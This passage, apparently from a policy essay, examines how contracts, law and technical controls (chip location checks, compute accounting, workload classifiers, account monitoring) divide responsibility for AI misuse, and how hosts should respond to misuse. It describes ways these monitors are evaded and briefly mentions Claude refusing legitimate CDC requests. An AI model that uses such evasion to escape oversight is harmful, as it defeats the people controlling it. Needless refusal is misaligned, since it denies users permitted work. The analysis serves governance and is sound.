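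Suppose a developer forbids political surveillance and an integrator resells its model to the interior ministry. If the integrator leaves the ban out of its own contract, the ministry has not agreed to it. The developer can sue the integrator for breach, but it probably has no contractual claim against the ministry. Even if the integrator includes the ban, it has little reason to enforce the ban against its best customer.

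The developer can reduce this problem by requiring the integrator to use the exact wording, identify its government customers and cut off any that break the rule. It can also reserve the right to enforce the rule itself where the law allows. Chip makers need such terms even more, because they have little contact with users. Nvidia could require its server makers to check every order against a list of blocked buyers. That would help only if Nvidia kept the list up to date, and buyers further down the chain could still resell the processors to people who had not agreed to the terms.

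### Information, audits and incident notice

An information clause obliges the customer to answer reasonable questions, perhaps within ten working days. An audit clause goes further and lets the supplier, or somebody it appoints, inspect records or equipment. Both make it easier to act on a suspicion. If the transcription firm can't say whose calls it is processing, the host can suspend it for failing to answer, without having to prove that it was eavesdropping.

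These rights do little if the supplier never uses them, and customers may have good reasons to resist. A hospital can't show patient records to the host's engineers, and an intelligence agency won't show its files to outsiders. An independent auditor can sometimes solve this by answering one agreed question, such as whether the calls belong to the customer, without giving the supplier the recordings.

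Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security users, shows how a contract could use existing evidence. Its monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The department and Anthropic could have agreed that an official inspector would review the highest scores and tell both of them whether the department had crossed an agreed limit. Anthropic would then learn about a breach without learning any military secrets.

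An incident notice clause requires a company that knows something has gone wrong to tell the others. The clause should say what counts as an incident, who must be told, and how soon. Short deadlines can add up to a long delay. If a deployer, an integrator and a host each have 72 hours to warn the next company in the chain, the model developer may hear nine days after the deployer did. Giving every company a list of contacts at all the others and requiring it to warn them at once is quicker.

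People outside the chain don't benefit from such a clause unless the contract names them. Before its agent broke into the Medicare website, OpenAI had no reason to have a contract with Services Australia, so only the law or ordinary decency could require it to give a prompt warning.

### Suspension

A suspension clause is the most likely to protect a victim, because it lets the supplier suspend its product or service while the facts are still in dispute. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. That figure is rough, because two language models classified the incidents and the records may leave out quiet shutdowns. Where someone could have stopped the system, the missing element was usually technical for physical harms and for AI agents. For economic, informational and societal harms it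 was usually legal or institutional, such as the authority to intervene, which a contract can supply fairly easily.

As Perez points out about the stop button on an escalator, a power to stop can fail in two ways. Nobody may press the button while a passenger is trapped, or somebody may press it for no reason and injure the riders. A clause that lets a host suspend any account "at its sole discretion" makes needless suspensions more likely. A clause that requires a court's finding of guilt makes it almost certain that the host will fail to suspend an account when it should, especially if the customer controls the courts.

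A better clause would specify who at the host can suspend service, what evidence they need, and which services they can suspend. In the interior ministry's contract, it might let a named executive suspend transcription, but not hospital records, after a credible report backed by documents. The host would have to preserve its logs and hear the ministry's reply within a few days. The clause should also specify when service resumes, which is almost entirely missing from laws on stopping AI systems, according to Perez.

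However precise the suspension clause is, the supplier must also be able to cut off one customer without cutting off the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and one of them did not return worldwide until 1 July.

### Who pays

Contracts usually end up setting who pays and how much. In an *indemnity*, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Typically, the customer must cover the host's losses if someone sues the host over the customer's misuse. A liability cap limits what the host owes the customer, often to the fees for a certain number of months. Neither term normally limits what a victim can claim, because the victim never agreed to the contract.

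Making the party that chose the harmful use pay for it is often fair, but it can weaken the host's reason to take care. Suppose a host faces a 2 per cent chance of a £1 million claim from people whose calls a customer transcribes illegally. A check costing £5,000 would halve that chance, cutting the expected loss from £20,000 to £10,000. If the customer has promised to cover 90 per cent of any claim, the host's own expected loss falls only from £2,000 to £1,000, so the check no longer seems worth the money and the people on the calls remain at the original risk. If the customer is a three-person firm, it probably couldn't pay the £900,000 it promised.

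The contract could instead withdraw the indemnity if the host knew of the misuse or skipped an agreed check. It could also require risky customers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to vet them too.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud hosts have long used a "shared responsibility model" to divide security work with their customers. Amazon says it is responsible for security "of" the cloud, such as its buildings and machines, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, such as passwords and settings. The division depends on the product. A customer that rents bare servers has to update the software on them, while the host does most of this for a managed database.

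ISACA extends the model to AI. It compares the developer to a car manufacturer, which has to build a safe car and write the manual. The platform is like a dealership, and the user is like a driver and must check the AI's output and use it lawfully. This division helps prevent accidents because each party knows its job, and customers can't assume that the host has chosen passwords for them.

But a contract that divides the tasks doesn't settle who is to blame, because blame also depends on what each party knows. A driver is responsible for speeding, and a car dealer who knows nothing about it is not. But if the dealer hands over the keys after the driver has said he is going to run somebody down, the rental agreement doesn't excuse him. Similarly, a host's contract may make the customer solely responsible for using transcription lawfully. Once the host has read leaked documents about the ministry's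 arrests, that clause no longer excuses it, and it has to do something.

The clause does affect blame in a more limited way. If a customer has agreed to obtain a warrant for every call it transcribes, and nothing suggests that it is failing to do so, the host can reasonably rely on that promise. The host would have had more reason to ask about warrants if nobody had agreed to obtain them. So a contract can change what a supplier ought to have checked, who does the work and who bears the cost, but it can't remove the responsibility that comes from what the supplier knows.

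### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

Bargaining power decides how most contracts divide these tasks, but European law sets some of the terms for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help the police assess evidence. The EU AI Act puts most of the duties on the system's *provider*, the company that develops or commissions the system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. (The word has a different sense in "infrastructure provider".) Article 25 defines when those duties move to somebody else.

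Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants would take on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The original provider must then give the new provider information and reasonable technical access.

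The developer escapes that duty to cooperate if it clearly said that its system was not to be made high-risk. One sentence in the terms can therefore remove the legal duty, but it does much less to reduce the developer's moral responsibility. If a developer forbids using its system to rank applicants but knowingly sells it to hundreds of agencies that do so, it doesn't mean the rule it wrote.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

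This clearly covers a developer whose model sits inside the recruitment tool, and probably a host that sells ready-made transcription as part of it. It is less certain whether rented servers count as a "service" used in the system, because the Act's explanatory text mainly concerns things that go into building a system, such as training, testing and software integration. A chip maker that sold processors to the host and has no contract with the provider is even less likely to be covered. Even when Article 25 applies to infrastructure, it requires help with compliance but doesn't require a host to investigate its customers or refuse them service.

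These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a supplier to an army has to rely on its contract.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon Web Services signed a $1.2 billion deal with Israel, known as Project Nimbus, to build data centres in the country and provide cloud services to public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids either company from shutting down its services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains exceptions or how it fits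 with the companies' acceptable-use policies.

A government has a respectable reason to want such a clause, since it would be reckless to move hospital and tax records to a foreign company that could cut off access under pressure from its staff or another state. The ban on a complete shutdown addresses that risk. The ban on refusing particular entities is much harder to defend, because it seems to rule out the most careful response to a grave wrong, cutting off the body responsible while leaving the hospitals running. A narrower promise could have protected essential civilian services by name and let the suppliers suspend other services for serious abuse. By comparison, Microsoft was able to enforce its ordinary terms against an Israeli military customer.

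According to Breese, Google has said that its work with Israel is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. This statement describes the purpose of the work but doesn't bind the customer. If the reported terms are accurate, Google might have no contractual way to stop a security agency from using the service for such workloads.

A supplier that signs away its right to refuse still has a duty to stop helping with a grave wrong, because promising complicity in advance doesn't make it acceptable. But the promise makes stopping more expensive, and the supplier should answer for having made it if the danger was foreseeable. The Nimbus deal still stands after five years, and some Google staff still object to it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who worked on cutting the power grid's carbon emissions, told Breese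 that she felt hypocritical talking about the good her team did while nobody mentioned Nimbus.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, began because the company refused to give up usage limits. The terms are in the court record. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for its work had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The department had not treated these limits as a security risk, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

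In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

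The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't technically enforce the disputed limits, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in use. The written promise still had some value even though Anthropic couldn't monitor compliance, because officials who broke it would have known they were doing so, and Anthropic could have refused to renew the contract if a leak had exposed them.

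The strongest argument for the department is that a company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, gave two examples. He said that Anthropic had suggested officials could phone it for an exception to a limit, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to that operation.

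A military at war can't sensibly phone a supplier for permission, so there is reason to write the exceptions down beforehand and agree on a channel through which the supplier can ask questions without seeming to threaten anybody. That doesn't mean a supplier can't set limits. Of Anthropic's two reasons for its limits, reliability is the easier to defend, since a developer knows its model's weaknesses. On surveillance, Anthropic asks for more than Congress has required, and critics can fairly say that elected politicians should settle such questions. Even so, declining to take part is different from controlling what the government does, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

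Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth's designation broke the procurement statute he relied on. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas's reason was that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

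The disagreement is partly about future models. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't touch a model already in use, but the department would soon need newer ones. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas said at the hearing in May that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". The department tests each new model before using it, which should reduce the danger of hidden changes, though testing may not catch them all. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

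The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court held that suppliers are forbidden to limit how the military uses their products, or that the military must buy from suppliers that set such limits.

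Keeping the two limits could cost Anthropic several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, by its own evidence, if the government's measures are reinstated in full. Few suppliers could risk that, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many others to choose from that had never raised such concerns. In January 2026 he had already ordered the department to include "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. If that order is enforced, a developer that wants stricter limits will have to give up the sale or persuade Congress to write those limits into law.

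## Building controls into chips, data centres and models

A chip maker whose contract forbids resale to blocked buyers still has to find out whether anyone has resold chips to them. Technical controls can help detect such resale, and some can stop misuse before anyone complains. They also affect blame, because what a supplier can see and stop depends partly on what it has built.

### Checking where chips are

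US export rules on advanced chips depend heavily on where the chips end up, so the most developed chip-level controls check location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares several methods that regulators could introduce within about a year. Its ratings of how reliably each method would detect a violation are judgements, not test results.

| Method | How it works | What defeats it | Rating |
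|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | An inspector visits the data centre and compares serial numbers with export records | Dummy servers, forged labels, impostors | High |
| Video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera wherever a remote auditor tells them to go | Staged rooms, AI-generated video | Medium |
| Random return request | The owner must send a particular chip to a nearby US office within 24 to 48 hours | Replicas, swapped serial numbers | High |
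| Delay-based check | A server at a known place times the chip's reply to a message | Manipulated network routes, a compromised server | High |

Inspections can fail, even though they are a highly rated method. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a data centre with non-working replica servers that carried the manufacturer's labels, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch servers on to check that they work.

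The delay-based check times a chip's reply to a server to limit how far away the chip can be. Each advanced chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which it uses to prove its identity when it replies. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it can be at most about 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds, even through perfectly straight fibre.

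Real networks are slower and less direct than this. If the check estimates distance from typical internet speeds, a smuggler with a fast private line could make a distant chip seem closer than it is. Owners can also delay the replies to hide where a chip is. A very short delay is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a long one is only a reason for the inspector to ask questions. Someone who gains control of the timing server can fake the result.

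Engineers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the basic software that runs on the chip, would cost under $1 million, and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported advanced chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

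A location check misses diversion during shipping, because a chip still in its crate can't respond. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a customer in another country can use a processor in Singapore over the internet.

### Limits inside the chip

Other proposals would make the chip restrict its own use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to pause the training of dangerously powerful models, and lists four such limits. An operation cap would stop a chip after a set number of calculations. Offline licensing would require the chip to have a new digital permit from time to time, but not an internet connection. Fixed sets would let a chip work only with an approved group of other chips, so that nobody could secretly assemble a huge cluster. Model locking would restrict which models a chip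 can run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design for the cap in which small security blocks, scattered across the chip, each hold an allowance that falls as the chip calculates. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. There is room for them on the chip, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and an owner with access to the firmware might tamper with them.

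A cap limits the number of calculations, whatever their purpose. It might stop a company training an enormous model in secret, but it would hardly affect a police force that transcribes telephone calls. The permits also create a new danger, because whoever issues them could shut down a hospital's computers as easily as a police force's.

### Knowing the customer

Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud hosts can restrict access by country. To refuse a particular customer, a host needs to know who the customer is.

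In a thorough know-your-customer check, the supplier collects the buyer's registration number, owners, directors, intended use and the location of its machines. It then compares the names with official lists of sanctioned and military buyers, often using software that searches company registers for hidden owners. Avellar and Grunewald propose this for high-risk chip exports, and a cloud host could run a similar check. The check catches a buyer that is on a list or belongs to somebody who is, but misses a front company whose true owner appears in no register.

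The supplier can also check whether the order fits the buyer's business. This would catch the three-person firm that transcribes 20,000 hours of calls a month, unless it was registered as a call-centre contractor. Avellar and Grunewald give this check a low rating because a capable adversary can set up or buy a company in a suitable line of business.

American export guidance also tells suppliers not to "self-blind", such as by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the product for. Suppliers that do this are wilfully ignorant, and they could stop without any new technology.

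### Counting operations

A customer can lie about its name and purpose, but it has much less control over the host's own billing records. Heim and colleagues propose using them for *compute accounting*, an estimate of how many calculations a customer has performed. The formula is:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed at which the chips actually run. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses them at 40 per cent. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

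10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations

Several rules and proposals have used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for official attention to model training. This customer has performed about 1 per cent of that and would need nearly eight years to reach the threshold with the same chips. To reach it in 90 days, it would have to rent about 32,000 chips.

The host may not know the utilisation, but it can still calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. If the chips had run at full speed for the whole month, the total would have been 2.59 × 10²⁴ operations, under 3 per cent of the threshold. The host can therefore rule out most customers from their bills alone. For the few that remain, it can measure utilisation directly or estimate it from electricity use.

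The obvious way to evade a compute threshold is to divide the training among several hosts. If a customer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in four equal stages at four hosts, each host counts only 3 × 10²⁵. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts also look at the rate of use, because a customer that rents tens of thousands of chips for three weeks is unusual even if its total stays below the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald would have hosts share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. That would make splitting harder, but if one host wrongly suspected a customer, the others could come to suspect it too.

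### Recognising what a job is

*Workload classification* means working out what kind of job a customer is running without reading its code or data. Training a large model is recognisable because thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular ways, and send little to the outside world. A model that answers users' questions exchanges much more data with the internet, and its load rises and falls with demand.

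Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise such patterns. On more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse results in a commercial data centre, including that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves and used only a few hardware arrangements. Even at a 5 per cent error rate, a host with 2,000 large jobs would misclassify about 100 of them, which may be too many if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

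The bigger gap is that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who are trying to evade them, as Ansari notes. A customer could vary the load, add pointless calculations or spread the job across several hosts. This would probably make the work slower and more expensive, which might deter a company but not a government. Electricity use alone is an even less reliable signal, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run.

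Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, checking the declaration with the classifier, and having a person follow up when the two disagree. This is sensible because the host then uses the software only to choose whom to question. But even with a perfect classifier, the host would learn only that the interior ministry is running a transcription model, not whose calls the ministry is transcribing.

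### Privacy and encrypted computing

To learn more, the host would have to look at the customer's code or data. Hosts promise not to do this without permission, except where the law compels them or the machines need repair, and many customers would leave a host that broke that promise. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that if a government forced hosts to look, or to build tools for decrypting customers' data, this would raise questions under the American constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. It compares the issue to the old dispute over "back doors" in encryption. The comparison is apt because a tool built to decrypt one customer's data for a good reason could also be misused to read another's, such as a newspaper's.

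Some hosts cannot see what their customers are running. *Confidential computing* uses a protected area inside the processor to hide a customer's code and data from the host while the program runs. Nvidia's H100 and many ordinary server chips support it. Hospitals have good reasons to use it, but it could also hide a secret police force's work from the host.

The technique doesn't hide everything from the host, which still has its billing records. It may also allow a new kind of check, in which the protected area is used to prove one fact to outsiders, such as that a developer ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to fully validate this in commercial use. It also requires the customer's cooperation. A host could require such a proof for the largest training jobs, but no simple proof would show that a list of names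 contains only criminals.

### Why counting operations misses most misuse

Compute accounting can find a company that trains a huge model, but a small eavesdropping operation uses far too little computing to reach the threshold. If a chip transcribes 100 hours of speech in an hour, the police's front company needs only 200 chip-hours a month. At the speed and utilisation in the example above, that is about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations a month, so the firm would take roughly 29,000 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the worst uses of AI, including weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing either.

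The threshold is also a less reliable guide to training than it used to be. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the most powerful ones may still have exceeded the threshold.

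Even with that qualification, the trend weakens the case for a fixed number. A developer can also make up for less training by letting the finished model do more computation on each question. Ansari suggests that an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts and reasons at length. The customer with 1,000 chips performed slightly more than 10²⁴ operations in a month.

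Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would catch this customer, but also many harmless ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set themselves limits based partly on *loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Pachocki's proposal would also leave the measuring to developers, because a host can't work out a model's loss from a customer's bill.

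### Attempts to require customer checks

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud hosts verify the identity of their foreign customers. It had not finalised the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that the proposal partly relied on. That order had also set reporting requirements for the owners of clusters with a combined speed of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example.

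In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing to train one of the biggest models, ask about the customer's purpose, and be able to shut down its work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting, among other things, that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. California's 2025 law on frontier AI places duties on large developers but leaves out the checks on cloud customers.

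Avellar and Grunewald report that, as of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, so a foreign company barred from buying a chip could often rent one. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, can attach conditions on cloud use to a chip licence. Americans may also need a licence to help train models if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for certain embargoed countries. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the bureau regulate remote access to advanced chips more generally.

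Apart from such exceptions and ordinary sanctions law, American hosts still largely decide for themselves how closely to check their customers. Even if they had been in force, most of these measures would not have helped the people whose calls the front company transcribed. SB 1047 and the cluster reports concerned very large training jobs. Only the Commerce proposal, which also covered ordinary foreign customers, might have made the host verify the firm's identity, and the firm could still have presented respectable papers.

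### Refusals and account monitoring

Model developers can act much closer to the misuse. The most familiar safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. A refusal takes effect at once and doesn't require anyone to read the user's messages. But the decision to refuse depends on what the model is told. If an officer says he is a historian and asks it to sort letters by their writers' attitude to the government, it may well help him. It may also refuse people who have good reasons for asking, as Claude did when it refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

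Account monitoring can detect patterns that no single message reveals. A user with one letter might be a historian, but historical research is a less likely explanation for 10,000 recent letters with home addresses. A developer or host that notices this can question the customer or suspend the account. The user's best way to avoid detection is to spread the work over many accounts. Identity checks make this harder, because 50 verified customers are more difficult to invent than 50 email addresses. To limit the intrusion on users, it seems best to automate the monitoring and let staff read messages only after a serious warning.

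Much of the technology for controlling finished models is ready, unlike on-chip metering. Of the twenty methods Ansari assessed, fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, though they vary in how well they withstand deliberate evasion. A developer that sells access to its model without monitoring accounts therefore can't easily claim that the tools don't exist.

Tests before release may also underestimate what users can do with a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, explain in *Position* that people can improve a finished model's results by giving it tools, more computing time or special data. In one of their examples, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025. A developer can't anticipate every such system, so Goemans and colleagues want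 monitoring after release and controls at cloud hosts to supplement the model's safeguards. Their argument can be judged on its merits, although Google has a commercial interest in how the law divides these duties.

### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill. This matters most for an *open-weight* model, one whose weights the developer publishes so that anyone can download and run it. Users don't need an account with the developer, so it has no accounts to monitor or suspend. They can also train the model further, which Ansari notes can remove its built-in safeguards. Teaching the model a skill it never learned is harder than removing a refusal, though someone with suitable material could still try.

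Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained on the uncut data.

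The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker who can try several targets may hardly notice. Moonshot still gave the public a far better hacking tool than its previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3 per cent of the tasks. Filtering has limits because a model that learns ordinary programming skills, such as repairing software, also learns much of what it needs for hacking.

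Moonshot said it made the cuts so that the release would not raise the limit of what freely available models can do. By its own count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7 per cent. This argument is stronger than the excuse that another company would have sold the product anyway, because the rival model exists and anybody can download it. If the figures are right, Kimi added less to the danger than its score suggests. But if every developer may go as far as the last one, the limit will only rise.

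Some users who download a model's weights still need the cloud to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion *parameters*, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they fill about 1.5 terabytes, several times what one advanced chip can hold. Most people who want to run it will therefore have to rent servers, and a host that learns of a grave misuse can cut the user off. No one in the supply chain can do that when the user runs a smaller model on a good home computer.

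### Blame for a control that nobody built

Even if a supplier truthfully says it had no way to stop a misuse, it may be to blame for lacking one. That depends on what it could have foreseen and built at the time, and on how much the control would have harmed other people. For example, a control that protects dissidents may put hospital patients at risk.

Nvidia would find it hard to argue that location checks were too expensive. On Avellar and Grunewald's figures, the first year would cost at most $13.5 million, or about 0.3 per cent of what Megaspeed alone spent on Nvidia servers. They suggest adding the check through a firmware update, so Nvidia might have offered it for some chips it had already sold. It would be unfair, though, to blame the company for not having location checks in 2022, since engineers first demonstrated them later. Similarly, a chip maker can't be at fault in 2026 for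 not having installed on-chip metering, which has no working prototype, but it could be at fault for refusing to start work on it if the danger was serious enough.

The easier a control is to build, the less excuse a company has for leaving it out. The host that served the front company could have written a rule that alerts somebody when a tiny firm buys thousands of hours of transcription. The rule would take a programmer perhaps a day to write and would use only the host's billing records. If the host never wrote it, the host was negligent and can't excuse itself by saying that its system didn't flag the purchase.

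Some suppliers give up the ability to see what customers do, sometimes for good reasons. A host that offers confidential computing protects its customers from thieves, its own staff and intrusive governments. But it would be blameworthy if it also deleted its billing records every week to avoid questions about them, because that would protect the host far more than its customers.

A duty to build controls can have limits even though a company could always build more, just as people can say when a building has too few locks or fire alarms. A better objection to the duty is that a control gives power to whoever can command it. For example, it would be odd to blame Anthropic for being unable to sort its users by nationality in June 2026. It had little reason to expect the government's order to cut off foreign nationals, and preparing for it would have meant collecting every user's nationality,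 data that other governments might then have demanded.

Even when a company is to blame for leaving out a control, that control might not have prevented a particular harm. Location checks would not have caught a host in Singapore that rented its chips to a foreign army, so failing to build them in would not make Nvidia responsible for what the army did.

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes one decision for all later users. It knows beforehand that it can't recall the model, so it can't use that as an excuse afterwards. Moonshot's responsibility for an attack using Kimi therefore depends mostly on what it knew when it released the weights, including whether it had good reason to think a model that solved 81 per cent of the tasks was safe enough to give to everyone.

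## Acting when misuse comes to light

A developer that has published a model's weights can do little when it hears about an attack, but a cloud host can usually still act. It can check the report, warn the customer, restrict one service, suspend the account, stop serving the customer altogether, tell other suppliers or the authorities, and help repair the harm. This order usually makes sense because the early steps do the least damage if the accusation is false. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend a similar range of responses for model developers, from blocking particular users to shutting a model down. They also recommend that companies decide beforehand what triggers a response and who can order it.

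### The order of responses

Suppose the interior ministry's host reads in a newspaper that the ministry is using its transcription service to find dissidents. The report may be wrong, so the host should first check it. It can compare the report with the ministry's bills and question the staff who worked on the account, without opening any of the ministry's files. But checking can become a way of putting off a decision. If the report has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the system it describes would lead to 20 wrongful arrests a week, the host can expect to contribute to 14 wrongful arrests for each week it spends checking. Pausing transcription in the meantime might delay some lawful investigations, but that would probably be less harmful.

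Warning the customer gives it a chance to explain, and may be enough if a few employees are misusing the service without their superiors' knowledge. But a warning could also give a guilty customer time to delete evidence or copy its data elsewhere, so the host should save its own logs first. If the abuse is serious and the evidence is good, the host should restrict the service before hearing the customer's reply.

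Restricting one service spares people who depend on the host's other services, such as the hospitals whose records it stores. But the ministry may have other accounts. It could put the recordings in another department's storage and transcribe them with software it installs itself. To be effective, a restriction has to cover storing and transcribing the recordings, whichever account the ministry pays from.

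Suspending the whole account closes more of these gaps, and is reasonable if the ministry lies or evades a narrower restriction. It also puts far more innocent people at risk. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which a developer limits use of a model for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and helps other safety-critical customers find a substitute. A host could prepare a similar list of services to keep running.

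If the host stops serving the ministry altogether, it no longer contributes to what the ministry does next, but it also loses most of its influence because it has nothing left to withhold. Leaving makes most sense when the ministry refuses to change or when most of its use of the service involves the abuse. If one unit is responsible and the host can isolate it, threatening to leave may achieve more than leaving.

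The host can tell the authorities, which can stop a private eavesdropper but is useless if the authorities themselves are eavesdropping. It can also warn other suppliers, though it may have promised the customer confidentiality, and a mistaken warning could lead all of an innocent customer's suppliers to drop it.

A host that contributed to the harm should help repair it, whether or not it keeps serving the customer. It can preserve records that victims need in court, pay for legal help or contribute to compensation. Its lawyers may object that payment looks like an admission of guilt. Finding the victims may also require someone to search the recordings, which would invade their privacy again. An independent body that victims can approach themselves may therefore be better. The host needs to preserve the records before the account closes, because it may delete them at that point.

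A host that continues service for the few days it needs to check a report of misuse isn't yet contributing knowingly, provided it really is checking. It becomes a knowing contributor once it has evidence that would convince a reasonable person, even if some doubt remains. It can't postpone that moment by prolonging the investigation, and afterwards it is excused only for the time it needs to disconnect the customer safely.

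### Microsoft and Unit 8200

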